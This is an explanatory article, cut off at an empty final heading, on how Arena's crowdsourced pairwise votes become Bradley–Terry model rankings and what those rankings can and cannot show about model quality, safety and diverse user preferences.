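# Crowdsourced pairwise preference rankings of AI models: what they measure about quality and safety

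## How do public votes become a ranking, and what is it taken to show?

A crowdsourced pairwise preference ranking orders AI models by public vote. A visitor to a website, called an arena, types a request, receives responses from two unnamed models, and picks the better answer. The site pools these votes, millions so far, and computes one score for each model. The best-known rankings cover chatbots, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but other arenas rank models that produce images, video or working web pages.

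Pairwise voting is a response to the limits of conventional benchmarks, which put a fixed set of questions to a model and check its replies against an answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks: the questions are seldom open-ended, they can leak over time into the text models learn from, and many real tasks have no single correct answer. For example, nobody can write an answer key for a wedding speech, but the person giving it can say which of two drafts she prefers. A site that asks only for that comparison does not need to teach thousands of strangers a common marking scheme.

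The main example is Arena, which began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under a research collective named LMSYS. The first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes from a single week. First place went to Vicuna, which LMSYS had built. The project moved to its own website, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 but kept its name (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 the founders formed a company and renamed the project LMArena, as Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported. On 28 January 2026 the company shortened the name to Arena, explaining that the platform had outgrown "LM", which stood for "language model". Older papers about Chatbot Arena or LMArena refer to the same service.

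### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Each battle starts with an empty text box. The founders deliberately suggested no questions because they hoped to collect varied requests that resemble everyday use. The prompts that LMSYS published in 2023 include a request for five tips on writing software with fewer bugs and another for a scene from a novel in which a "beautiful, wicked lamia" coils around an adventurer.

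The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation with both models until they prefer one. Few people continue for long. In the data that Chiang and colleagues described, up to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns. The visitor can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Arena then draws two new models for the next prompt, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

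Hiding the models' names keeps reputation out of the result, since a visitor who knew that one answer came from a famous company might vote for the company. Arena also lets people compare two models they pick by name, but according to its *FAQ*, those votes don't count toward the public rankings. A model can still reveal its identity in conversation, so the founders' software searched for words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic" and discarded the conversations that contained them. Developers also enter some unreleased models under code names to test them before launch.

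Some of the votes Arena counts now come from people who had chosen to chat with one particular model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in March 2026 the company began converting 10% of these direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and that it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. Arena discards converted chats where the person skips the vote, so all the votes from this source are decisive choices for one answer or the other. The requests are also longer and harder than those in ordinary battles, and more of them involve coding.

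### From votes to points

With 427 models on the list, as there were in late November 2026, there are 90,951 possible pairs. Arena needs a way of placing all the models on one scale, including pairs that have hardly met. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each competitor gets a single number, its strength, usually written θ (theta), and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

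P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

The Bradley–Terry model can also be written in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The logarithm of A's odds of beating B is θ_A − θ_B. Equal strengths give even odds, and a difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

The models' strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer estimates them by finding the scores that would have made the recorded votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. If there were only two models and A had won 60 of their 100 battles, their scores would differ by the amount that gives A a 60% chance of winning. With hundreds of models, no set of scores will match every pair exactly, so the procedure returns the best overall fit. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) explained that each tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

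For publication Arena stretches the strengths onto the scale familiar from chess, multiplying them by about 174 and adding a constant. If d is A's lead over B in points, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points thus means odds of 10 to 1. Smaller leads mean less than newcomers to the scale tend to expect.

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
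| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The constant is arbitrary, since adding 1000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. A score of 1500 therefore describes a model's ability only relative to the other models on the list. The top model would have the same lead whether voters found all the answers excellent or all of them mediocre.

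The first rankings, in 2023, instead used the Elo system that chess federations use. Elo predicts results with the same 400-point curve but updates ratings after each game. A player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the predicted result, and K scales the change.

The order of the games therefore affects the ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 points, with K at 32. A wins the first game and rises to 1016, while B drops to 984. B then wins the rematch. Because B now has the lower rating, it gains about 17.5 points and finishes on 1001.5, against 998.5 for A. B leads by three points only because its win came last. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same two games gives them equal ratings.

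In chess this behaviour is useful. Players improve and decline, so recent games ought to weigh more, and a federation can update two ratings without consulting every game ever played. LMSYS needed neither feature, because it held the complete record of votes and most of its models did not change after release. Elo also gave it unstable scores. At first it recomputed the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, which steadied them but gave margins of error that were too wide. In December 2023 it switched to one Bradley–Terry fit over all the votes. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes the trade-off in this switch. A running score adapts when the votes change in character but never settles, whereas a fit to the whole record does settle, provided there are fixed true scores to find.

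That proviso can fail when a company changes a model without changing its name. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When it separated them, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152. LMSYS could not say whether voters found the newer version worse or the voters themselves had changed over the summer, though the older version still did well in about 1,000 new votes.

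In January 2026, LMArena was still telling voters on its website that each choice updated the scores by Elo, two years after it stopped using that method. The current FAQ names Bradley–Terry instead.

### Reading a leaderboard

Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the text ranking with 1525 points in the week of 12 to 18 October 2026, according to tables published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Another Google model, a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, was thirtieth with 1476. The gap of 49 points is the same as between the two GPT-4s of 2023. It gives the leader an expected share of wins against the thirtieth-place model of 1/(1 + 10^(−49/400)), or about 57%.

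So the thirtieth-ranked model should win about 43 of every 100 votes against the top-ranked one, counting each tie as half a win. If a quarter of the votes were ties, the leader would have roughly 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties. Arena's calculation also includes style control, a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, and the raw share of votes in real battles can differ somewhat from the share that the points imply.

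The top models were even closer a month later. In Arena's (2026) text table of 22 November, based on 9,241,799 votes, Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model, had 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1520. Carbon would be expected to win about 51 of 100 comparisons with Argon, and about 55 of 100 with the fifteenth model, which had 1493 points. The differences a user would notice in a handful of chats are with models much lower in the table. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1305 points, Carbon would be expected to win 78% of comparisons.

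In the October table, Gemini 4 Argon scored 1525 ±9. The ±9 marks a confidence interval from 1516 to 1534. The score is based on 4,892 votes, and another 4,892 from similar visitors with similar prompts would have produced a slightly different score. The interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. Statisticians usually construct it so that, if the votes were collected and the interval recalculated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would give. More votes make the interval narrower. The high-effort version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 79,415 votes and an interval of only ±3.

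Some ranks are more certain than others because their score intervals overlap less. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was second with a score of 1507 ±8, so the top of its range was 1515, one point below the bottom of the leader's. Second place was much less certain than first, because Claude's range overlapped with that of every model from third to ninth. For this reason, Arena has published a "rank spread" beside each rank since November 2025, giving the best and worst positions that the intervals allow.

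The confidence interval around a model's score reflects only random variation among votes of the kind already collected. If the people who visit Arena differ from other users, or if they favor confident prose, a million more of their votes will narrow the interval without correcting the skew in the score.

### Who relies on the ranks

Arena has grown a great deal since the week it collected 4,700 votes. In January 2026 it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By June the platform had more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. The text table uses only a fraction of those votes, presumably because many belong to other leaderboards and others don't count, such as those cast while the models' names were visible.

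Developers publicise high ranks. In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader in every LMArena ranking. Sam Hind, a researcher at the University of Manchester, cites this example in a paper summarised by ZDNet Korea. He argues that companies now put their place on such sites ahead of technical performance when they present a model. According to LMArena (2026), OpenAI, Google and xAI also use the platform's evaluations to improve their models.

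In the same company statement, Peter Deng, an investor at the venture capital firm Felicis, calls the platform "essential infrastructure for every lab and enterprise". He had just led a funding round for it, so his praise is weak evidence of quality, but it shows what role the backers have in mind. According to AI Directory's summary of a report by the news site TechCrunch, ranks can influence decisions such as funding, launch timing and marketing.

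The press reports the rankings as competitive standings. IT之家, for example, reports weekly on which Chinese models have climbed. It warns readers that the list reflects users' subjective preferences rather than absolute ability, and that gaps within the margin of error amount to ties. But it still treats exact ranks as news, and a few lines after the warning it congratulates a newcomer on entering the list in thirtieth place.

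Arena's descriptions of what it measures have become more ambitious. In a 2024 conference presentation, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", a large claim but one only about satisfaction. The text leaderboard is now headed "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to democracy, as a mechanism for representing people. In October 2026 the company extended its claims to safety and alignment. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes it as saying that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe and aligned AI is in the hands of real people, and that Arena is taking on that role.

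Arena has a separate measure for this purpose, the Alignment Index, which it launched the same month. The index measures failures, such as unauthorised actions, in sessions where models carry out tasks as agents, rather than counting votes between two answers. A reader who sees the word "safe" in a story about Arena could still easily assume it refers to the famous text ranking.

### Four claims a rank might support

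Whether a rank supports these uses is a question of validity. In testing theory, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score, so the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Validity also differs from repeatability. A written driving exam might give a candidate the same mark every time she took it but reveal little about whether she can park.

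Suppose that model A ranks above model B. A reader might conclude any of the following, in rising order of ambition:

1. The people who voted preferred A's answers to B's, on the prompts that they chose to enter.
2. Users in general would prefer A's answers.
3. A does the tasks better: its code runs, its facts are right and its advice is sound.
4. A is safer than B.

Even a claim limited to what voters prefer involves some inference. Voters may rarely have compared models A and B directly, in which case the models' order depends mostly on how each did against other models and on whether one number per model can summarise those results. A can rank higher even if B won most of their direct comparisons.

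Extending the result to users in general also requires showing that Arena's visitors and their prompts resemble everyone else's, or that the differences do not affect the models' order. Arena's visitors are volunteers. A nurse who uses a chatbot to draft letters at work may never have heard of the site, and the ranking reflects requests like hers only if people like her vote.

The claim that higher-ranked models do tasks better depends on whether voters can recognise good work. Sometimes they can, as when a programmer runs both scripts before choosing. But a person who asks how a tax rule applies to him usually doesn't know the answer, so if both responses are fluent, he must judge them mostly by how they read. His vote then records his preference but is weak evidence of which answer was right.

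Votes are even weaker evidence of a model's safety. The person who asks for an answer also judges it, but a harmful answer may hurt someone else. For example, a visitor who wants to open a neighbour's lock has good reason to vote for clear instructions over a refusal. Votes on chat answers also contain no information about what a model would do with access to a company's computers.

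## What does the Bradley–Terry model assume, and do the votes fit it?

Arena's text table of 22 November 2026 is based on 9.2 million votes, which would be about 100 per pair of models if spread evenly over all possible pairs. A sample of 100 votes gives a win share only to within about 10 percentage points either way. To compare two models, the Bradley–Terry model therefore relies heavily on their results against other models, which requires assumptions about how people vote.

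### What the model assumes

Bradley–Terry gives each model one strength, which applies against every opponent and on every prompt. For 427 models, it describes 90,951 pairwise win rates with 426 differences in strength. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that such a description cannot represent a contest like rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. It also cannot represent a model that does unusually well against one opponent.

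A model's strength varies from prompt to prompt. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of seven topics, with a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those win rates would correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and just over 20 points. A single score averages such differences over whatever mix of prompts visitors enter.

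Because each model has a single strength, A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C (the product rule). Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, and B beats C 64% of the time. Odds of 64 to 36 are about 1.78 to 1, and 1.78 × 1.78 is about 3.16, so A must beat C about 76% of the time (3.16/4.16). In points, each 64% win rate is a lead of 100, and the two leads add up to 200. If A actually beat C 64% or 90% of the time, no three scores could fit all the results.

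The prediction depends on the curve that links strengths to win rates, but the difference is often small. A model that uses the normal distribution instead also predicts 76% here. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), researchers usually prefer Bradley–Terry's logistic curve because it allows for more upsets between unequal competitors and is easier to compute.

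The standard fit also treats every vote as independent. Ten votes from one person who prefers short answers count the same as ten from different people, although that person's votes will tend to lean the same way. Such clustering makes results vary more than they would if votes were independent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found 1.71 times the expected variation in Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, and 1.13 times in a smaller set from 2025. Some of the excess may come from other failures of the model rather than from repeat voters. Taken at face value, the larger figure means that margins of error calculated for independent votes should be about 30% wider.

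Bradley–Terry also assumes that each model's strength stays fixed over the period for which Arena pools votes. The two 2023 versions of GPT-4 cast doubt on this assumption. Fang and colleagues describe versions of Bradley–Terry in which strengths vary over time, but these leave fewer votes for estimating the strengths in each period.

The Bradley–Terry model can place all the AI models on a common scale only if comparisons link them, directly or through other models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's requirements, along with an unbiased sample of comparisons. Suppose Arena had tested its 2023 models only against each other, and its 2026 models only against each other. Adding 500 points to every 2026 model's score would not change the predictions for any of those battles, so the votes could not show which group was better. A few battles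 between the groups would put them on one scale, but the comparison between old and new models would then depend entirely on those battles. Removing models from Arena can weaken such links.

Finally, Bradley–Terry predicts only wins and losses, so Arena needs a rule for ties. Its half-win rule discards information: two models that split 100 decisive votes evenly look the same as two that tie 100 times. Other models predict ties directly. In one by Rao and Kupper (1967), voters call a tie unless the difference between the answers exceeds a threshold. In Davidson's (1970), the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions

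e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν

where d is the difference in strength and ν (nu) sets how common ties are. If two models are equally strong and ν is 1, each outcome has one chance in three. Ties become rarer as d grows, but the odds of a win against a loss are still e^d, exactly as in Bradley–Terry.

Ameli and colleagues went further by letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair. They calculated it from a few numbers per model instead of fitting a separate value for every pair, and this improved the fit to Arena's votes. They also allowed two models' performances to be correlated, so that both could do well or badly on the same occasions. The top of the ranking stayed much the same across the versions they fitted, but lower positions varied more.

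### What the scores mean when the model is wrong

LMSYS defined the scores as those that would best predict the votes if every pair of models were equally likely to meet. It measured error by cross-entropy, which penalises each prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. This definition does not require the model's assumptions to hold exactly.

LMSYS calculated its margins of error with the sandwich estimator, which remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. A narrow margin therefore means that the model's best approximation of voters' preferences has been estimated precisely, though that approximation may still be poor.

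When the model is wrong, the best scores depend on which pairs the voters see. Suppose that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The first two results imply that A should beat C 83% of the time, so no three scores can match all the results. With enough votes to make random error negligible, an ordinary fit would give these rankings:

| Battles shown | First place | Lead of A over B |
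|---|---|---|
| Only A–B and B–C, in equal numbers | A | 35 points |
| A–B and B–C nine times as often as A–C | A | 20 points |
| All three pairs equally often | B | −25 points |

Voters' preferences are the same in every row. When all three pairs are equally common, B ranks first because it wins 62.5% of its battles on average, against 57.5% for A. (With balanced data, Bradley–Terry ranks models by their average win rate, as does the Borda count, a voting rule.) But most voters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. Bradley–Terry's predicted win rates are off by 8.5 percentage points for all three pairs, and they wrongly favor B over A.

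To correct for uneven sampling, LMSYS weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of the site showing that pair. In the middle row of the table, each A–C vote would count nine times as much as a vote on either of the other pairs. B would then lead by 25 points, the same lead as if the site had shown all pairs equally often.

LMSYS had a good reason to show some pairs of models more often than others, because it then needed fewer votes. The method in its 2024 paper chooses a pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's margin of error. For evenly matched models, a 26th vote narrows the margin nearly 1,000 times as much as a 2,501st, so the method strongly favours pairs with few votes. It also favours close contests over lopsided ones, whose results are easier to predict. Choosing pairs this way does not in itself bias the fit, as Bakshi and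 colleagues note, because the choice depends only on votes already recorded.

However, weighting gives a rarely shown pair a large weight, so a few odd votes can move the scores more. If the site never shows a pair, there are no votes to weight, and the prediction for that pair depends entirely on the product rule. Giving every pair equal weight is also a decision about what the ranking should measure. A company choosing among the five best models may care little about how each does against the 300th-ranked model.

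The fitting method can also affect the ranking. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) constructed examples in which one item has a higher average share of wins than another but a lower Bradley–Terry score when the scores are calculated using a random walk among the items. The reversal persists as they add items, even though the overall departure from Bradley–Terry, by their measure, shrinks towards zero.

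### Do models beat each other in circles?

One way to test the product rule is to add up the log-odds around a loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that a single score per model can reproduce the win rates only if the sum is zero for every such loop. In the example above, the log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and −0.41 for C over A. They add up to 1.18, so single scores cannot reproduce these win rates.

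Xing applied this idea to human votes from Chatbot Arena and found larger discrepancies around loops than sampling noise would produce, so one score per model does not describe the votes exactly. That does little damage by itself, because a large enough dataset will expose a flaw in almost any simple model. With Makur and Singh's formal test, for example, quadrupling the votes per pair halves the size of the smallest departure that the test can reliably detect. The effect on the leaderboard depends on how large the departures are and where they occur.

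A loop can fail Xing's test even when the majorities give a clear order. In the example, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, but the odds don't multiply correctly. A circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is a more serious problem for a ranking because every possible order contradicts at least one majority.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, looked for such circles in win rates from four of Arena's leaderboards. They found none among five text models or the models that search the web. On the vision leaderboard, where models answer questions about images, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. They found another circle among three image generators. An older set of Chatbot Arena votes contained one among three weak chatbots.

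The circle of image generators is weak evidence, since its three win rates were 52%, 52% and 51%. Three equally good models would form a circle a quarter of the time by chance. Some of the circles may therefore reflect near-ties rather than a real conflict in voters' preferences.

Gharat and colleagues also tested strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley–Terry implies. Under this rule, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. All four sets of results violated it. For example, one image generator beat a second 63% of the time, and the second beat a third 52% of the time. The first should have beaten the third at least 63% of the time, and about 65% by the product rule, but it won only 60% of the time. Small errors in the win rates can also cause such violations.

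In all four sets, one model beat every other model. First place therefore had a clear meaning among the selected models, even where the order below it did not.

Bakshi and colleagues fitted a model that gives each competitor several numbers, enough to represent circular preferences like those in rock–paper–scissors, but it predicted held-out votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry. The departures from Bradley–Terry that Xing detected are real, but a general search for circular preferences seems to be a poor way to find the ones that matter.

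Xing attributes the departures to uneven attention. Two answers may split the vote because they are about equally good, or because the better one's advantage is hard to notice, such as a correct step in a long calculation. If some pairs require more careful reading than others, the log-odds need not sum to zero around a loop.

Votes can fit the Bradley–Terry model even if all voters share the same bias. If every voter gave the same bonus to a model's neat headings, the bonus would become part of that model's score, and the product rule could still hold perfectly. A perfect fit would therefore not show that votes track quality.

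### Near-copies

Bakshi and colleagues looked specifically for misfit in battles between related models. Economists and psychologists have long expected misfit when the options are similar. In an example that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960, a listener chooses between two recordings of the same piece of music. The choice depends on the few details in which the recordings differ, so a slightly better performance may win most of the time. Against a different kind of music, either recording's chances depend largely on the listener's taste.

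AI developers release many such near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues sorted pairs of models into four groups, using public names and documentation rather than the votes. The groups were versions of one model, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4; different sizes in one generation; other models from the same lab; and unrelated models. They then added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

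log-odds that A beats B = k × (θ_A − θ_B)

For unrelated models, k is set to 1. A larger k means that the votes are more one-sided than the gap between the two models' scores implies.

The main dataset contained 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Bakshi and colleagues excluded ties, then pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, which left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one model (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

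Meta's Llama 3 shows the effect. The version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the version with 8 billion. Their results against other opponents they had both faced implied that the larger version would win only 60.3%. In rating points, its head-to-head lead was about 105 and its implied lead about 73. With that many direct votes, random error is only about one percentage point either way, so luck in those battles is unlikely to explain the gap.

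Bakshi and colleagues got similar results from a check that did not require fitting scores. For each pair of models, they compared the direct log-odds with those implied by shared opponents. Between unrelated models, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times the implied ones, almost exactly the ratio of 1 that the product rule predicts. The ratio was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

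The multipliers stayed above 1 in a range of further checks, although some changed considerably:

| Analysis by Bakshi and colleagues | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, with all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half wins, as Arena counts them | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
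| A separate score for each model each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Newer votes, April to July 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

If related models met each other in different weeks from their other battles, changes in model strengths or voters over time might have made their results look inconsistent. But using weekly scores, which compare results within the same week, barely changed the multipliers.

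Ties matter more. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions and 43% of those between sizes, against 35% for unrelated models. But when voters do choose between related models, the choice is more one-sided. Arena counts ties as half wins, which pulls these models' results towards even and hides part of the effect. Under that rule, the multiplier for versions is only 1.19, enough to turn a predicted 55% into 56%.

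The 2025 votes, 135,634 of them on 53 newer models, provide a weaker replication. Together, the three multipliers differed from 1 by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for the extra variation between votes), but the individual estimates were much less certain. When Bakshi and colleagues required 50 decisive votes per pair, as in the main analysis, the interval for versions ran from 0.97 to 2.37. The newer results are consistent with the older ones but could not have established the effect by themselves.

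### Why votes between relatives are more decisive

Bakshi and colleagues suggest correlated noise as an explanation. We can treat a voter's reaction to an answer as the model's strength plus some noise, such as how well the prompt suits the model. Related models probably share much of this noise, so the shared part cancels when a voter compares them, and a small difference in strength shows up more clearly.

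If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the noise in two related models, and ρ₀ is the correlation for unrelated ones, the multiplier is approximately

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

If unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions. But unrelated models probably share some noise too, because they learn from overlapping data. If their correlation is 0.3, the correlation between versions rises to 0.63.

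There is some direct evidence that ratings of related models rise and fall together. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated several answers on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues removed other influences and found a correlation of 0.50 between ratings of two versions of the same model, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models.

They also had four language models judge answers to 200 Arena prompts. A model's share of wins on a prompt correlated at 0.35 with that of another version of the same model, and at 0.09 with that of an unrelated model.

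Bakshi and colleagues used the same judges to test Debreu's idea with three answers at once, which Arena never shows. If a near-copy of A is added to a choice between A and B, it should take votes mainly from A. Adding one raised B's odds against A by about 10%, compared with adding an unrelated model of similar strength. But when they compared choices on the same prompt, the average shift was only about 3% and could have been chance. Much of the effect may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts, rather than from how a judge weighs similar answers.

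Surface similarity between answers also predicts how decisive the votes are. In the 2025 votes, pairs of models with more similar wording had more decisive votes, and the models' family relationship added little information once the analysis included wording. In votes from summer 2024, formatting was a better predictor than wording, and family still added information. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both sets. None of this establishes a cause, and Arena's data cannot rule out the alternative explanation that voters disagree about qualities that related models share.

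The results are evidence against uneven attention as the main explanation for this misfit. If near-copies were just harder to tell apart, votes between them should be closer to even than their scores imply, but the decisive votes are more lopsided than the scores imply.

### How much the misfit matters

Correcting for family relationships hardly changes the leaderboard. On the 2023–24 votes, Bakshi and colleagues' correction changed a model's score by 2.2 points on average and never by more than 8. Ranks changed by at most three places, and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, where the product rule held well on average, so those votes largely determined the scores.

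Bradley–Terry is therefore a reasonable summary of the broad order of models in these votes. A model that leads another by 100 points is very unlikely to rank higher because of this kind of misfit. Close ranks are less certain. On the 2025 votes, a correction based on the similarity of answers moved some models by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike other models' answers, but only 7 points separated first and second place in November 2026.

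The correction also barely improved predictions overall. It reduced the average prediction error on votes left out of the fit by about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better. When Bakshi and colleagues learned the correction from the older votes and applied it unchanged to related models in the 2025 set, the improvement in predicted wins was too small to distinguish from zero.

Misfit matters more for the predicted odds between a new version of a model and the old one, which is often the comparison a developer most wants. Across all related pairs in the 2023–24 votes, the log-odds from plain scores were about 9% too close to even. The average error is modest, turning a true win rate of 61% into a predicted 60%, but it can be much larger for particular pairs, as it was for Llama 3.

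A developer can avoid this error by running more battles between the two versions. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 direct votes measured the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected. It takes roughly 400 direct votes to bring random error down to that level, so with only a few dozen, the leaderboard scores may still give the better estimate. With more than 400, the head-to-head result is the better guide to how much voters prefer the new version.

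## What does one ranking mean when voters disagree?

A 60% win rate for A over B can arise in two ways. Every voter might find the models close and pick A six times out of ten, or 60% of voters might always pick A while the other 40% always pick B. The Bradley–Terry model fits both sets of votes equally well and gives A a 70-point lead in both cases, though no voter in the second case has a 60% chance of picking A.

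### What the pooled scores average

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry ranks options by Borda count, or average share of wins, even when voters have different tastes, provided that they compare every pair equally often and the number of votes is unlimited. The name comes from an election rule in which voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for each rival placed lower on a ballot. The paper is about training chatbots on people's comparisons, where developers commonly use the same formula.

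The result holds because the best-fitting scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If A has a higher score than C, A's predicted win rate is higher than C's against every other opponent and above half in their direct battles. A therefore has more predicted wins than C, and so more actual wins. A model's losses count the same whether they come from indecisive voters or from a bloc that always votes the other way. Arena weights pairs equally, which brings its ranking close to the conditions of the proof.

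A model's average win rate over all opponents depends on which models it faces. Suppose that 60% of voters like short answers and prefer A, a terse model, to B, a thorough one. With only these two on the list, A leads by 70 points. Then the list gains C, a thorough model that everyone finds slightly worse than B. Voters who like short answers rank the three A, B, C, and the rest rank them B, C, A. A still wins 60% of its battles against each rival. B wins 40% of its battles against A and all of those against C, for an average of 70%. A Bradley–Terry fit now puts B ahead of A by 53 points, although no voter's preference between A and B has changed.

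On a list of 427 models, one new model has little weight in each average, so it can reorder only models that were nearly tied. A large group of similar new models can change the order more, which matters if developers enter many near-copies.

A Borda count also doesn't measure how much each voter cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions and asks its users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of benefit from the information, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. The average user gains 3.2 units, but the information loses the vote by 80 to 20. A Borda ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit even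 when the majority in every pair favours the option with the higher average benefit.

Votes might still reflect how strongly people feel, because people choose more consistently when they care more. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes this by having each person's choices follow Bradley–Terry with that person's own scores for each task. Even then, one vote per person is not enough to find the model with the highest average score. Suppose that 80% of voters would pick B 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points in their personal scores. The other 20% would pick A 90% of the time, a lead of 382 points. The votes split evenly, but averaging the personal leads puts A ahead by 20 points. Swapping the two models gives the same even split but puts B ahead by 20 points.

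Several votes by the same person on the same pair and task would help separate these cases. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only logarithmically as the smallest gap between models shrinks. In their simulations, a method that randomly varies the number of repeats required an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons, though some voters had to give more. Arena doesn't collect such repeats. Its January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, on whatever prompts and pairs came up. The ranking therefore can't establish which model satisfies people most on average, unless one assumes something about how tastes vary.

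### Two populations that cast the same votes

A single ranking can also fail to reflect the preferences of a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models and two populations, one split into opposing camps and the other with varied preferences.

| Population | Share of voters | Order of preference, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
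| Split | 60% | A B C D E F |
| Split | 40% | F E D C B A |
| Varied | 10% for each order | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet 60% of the time, so Bradley–Terry ranks them A, B, C, D, E, F in both.

Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the varied population, A is the favourite of 50% of users, B of 30% and C of 20%, so everyone finds their favourite. In the split population, the top three are the three models that 40% of users like least, and those users' favourite, F, is ranked last.

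A different formula for turning win rates into scores would not tell the two populations apart, because their win rates are identical. That requires at least two votes from the same person. Among people who prefer B to A, everyone in the split population also prefers C to B, compared with only a quarter in the varied population.

### Local stability

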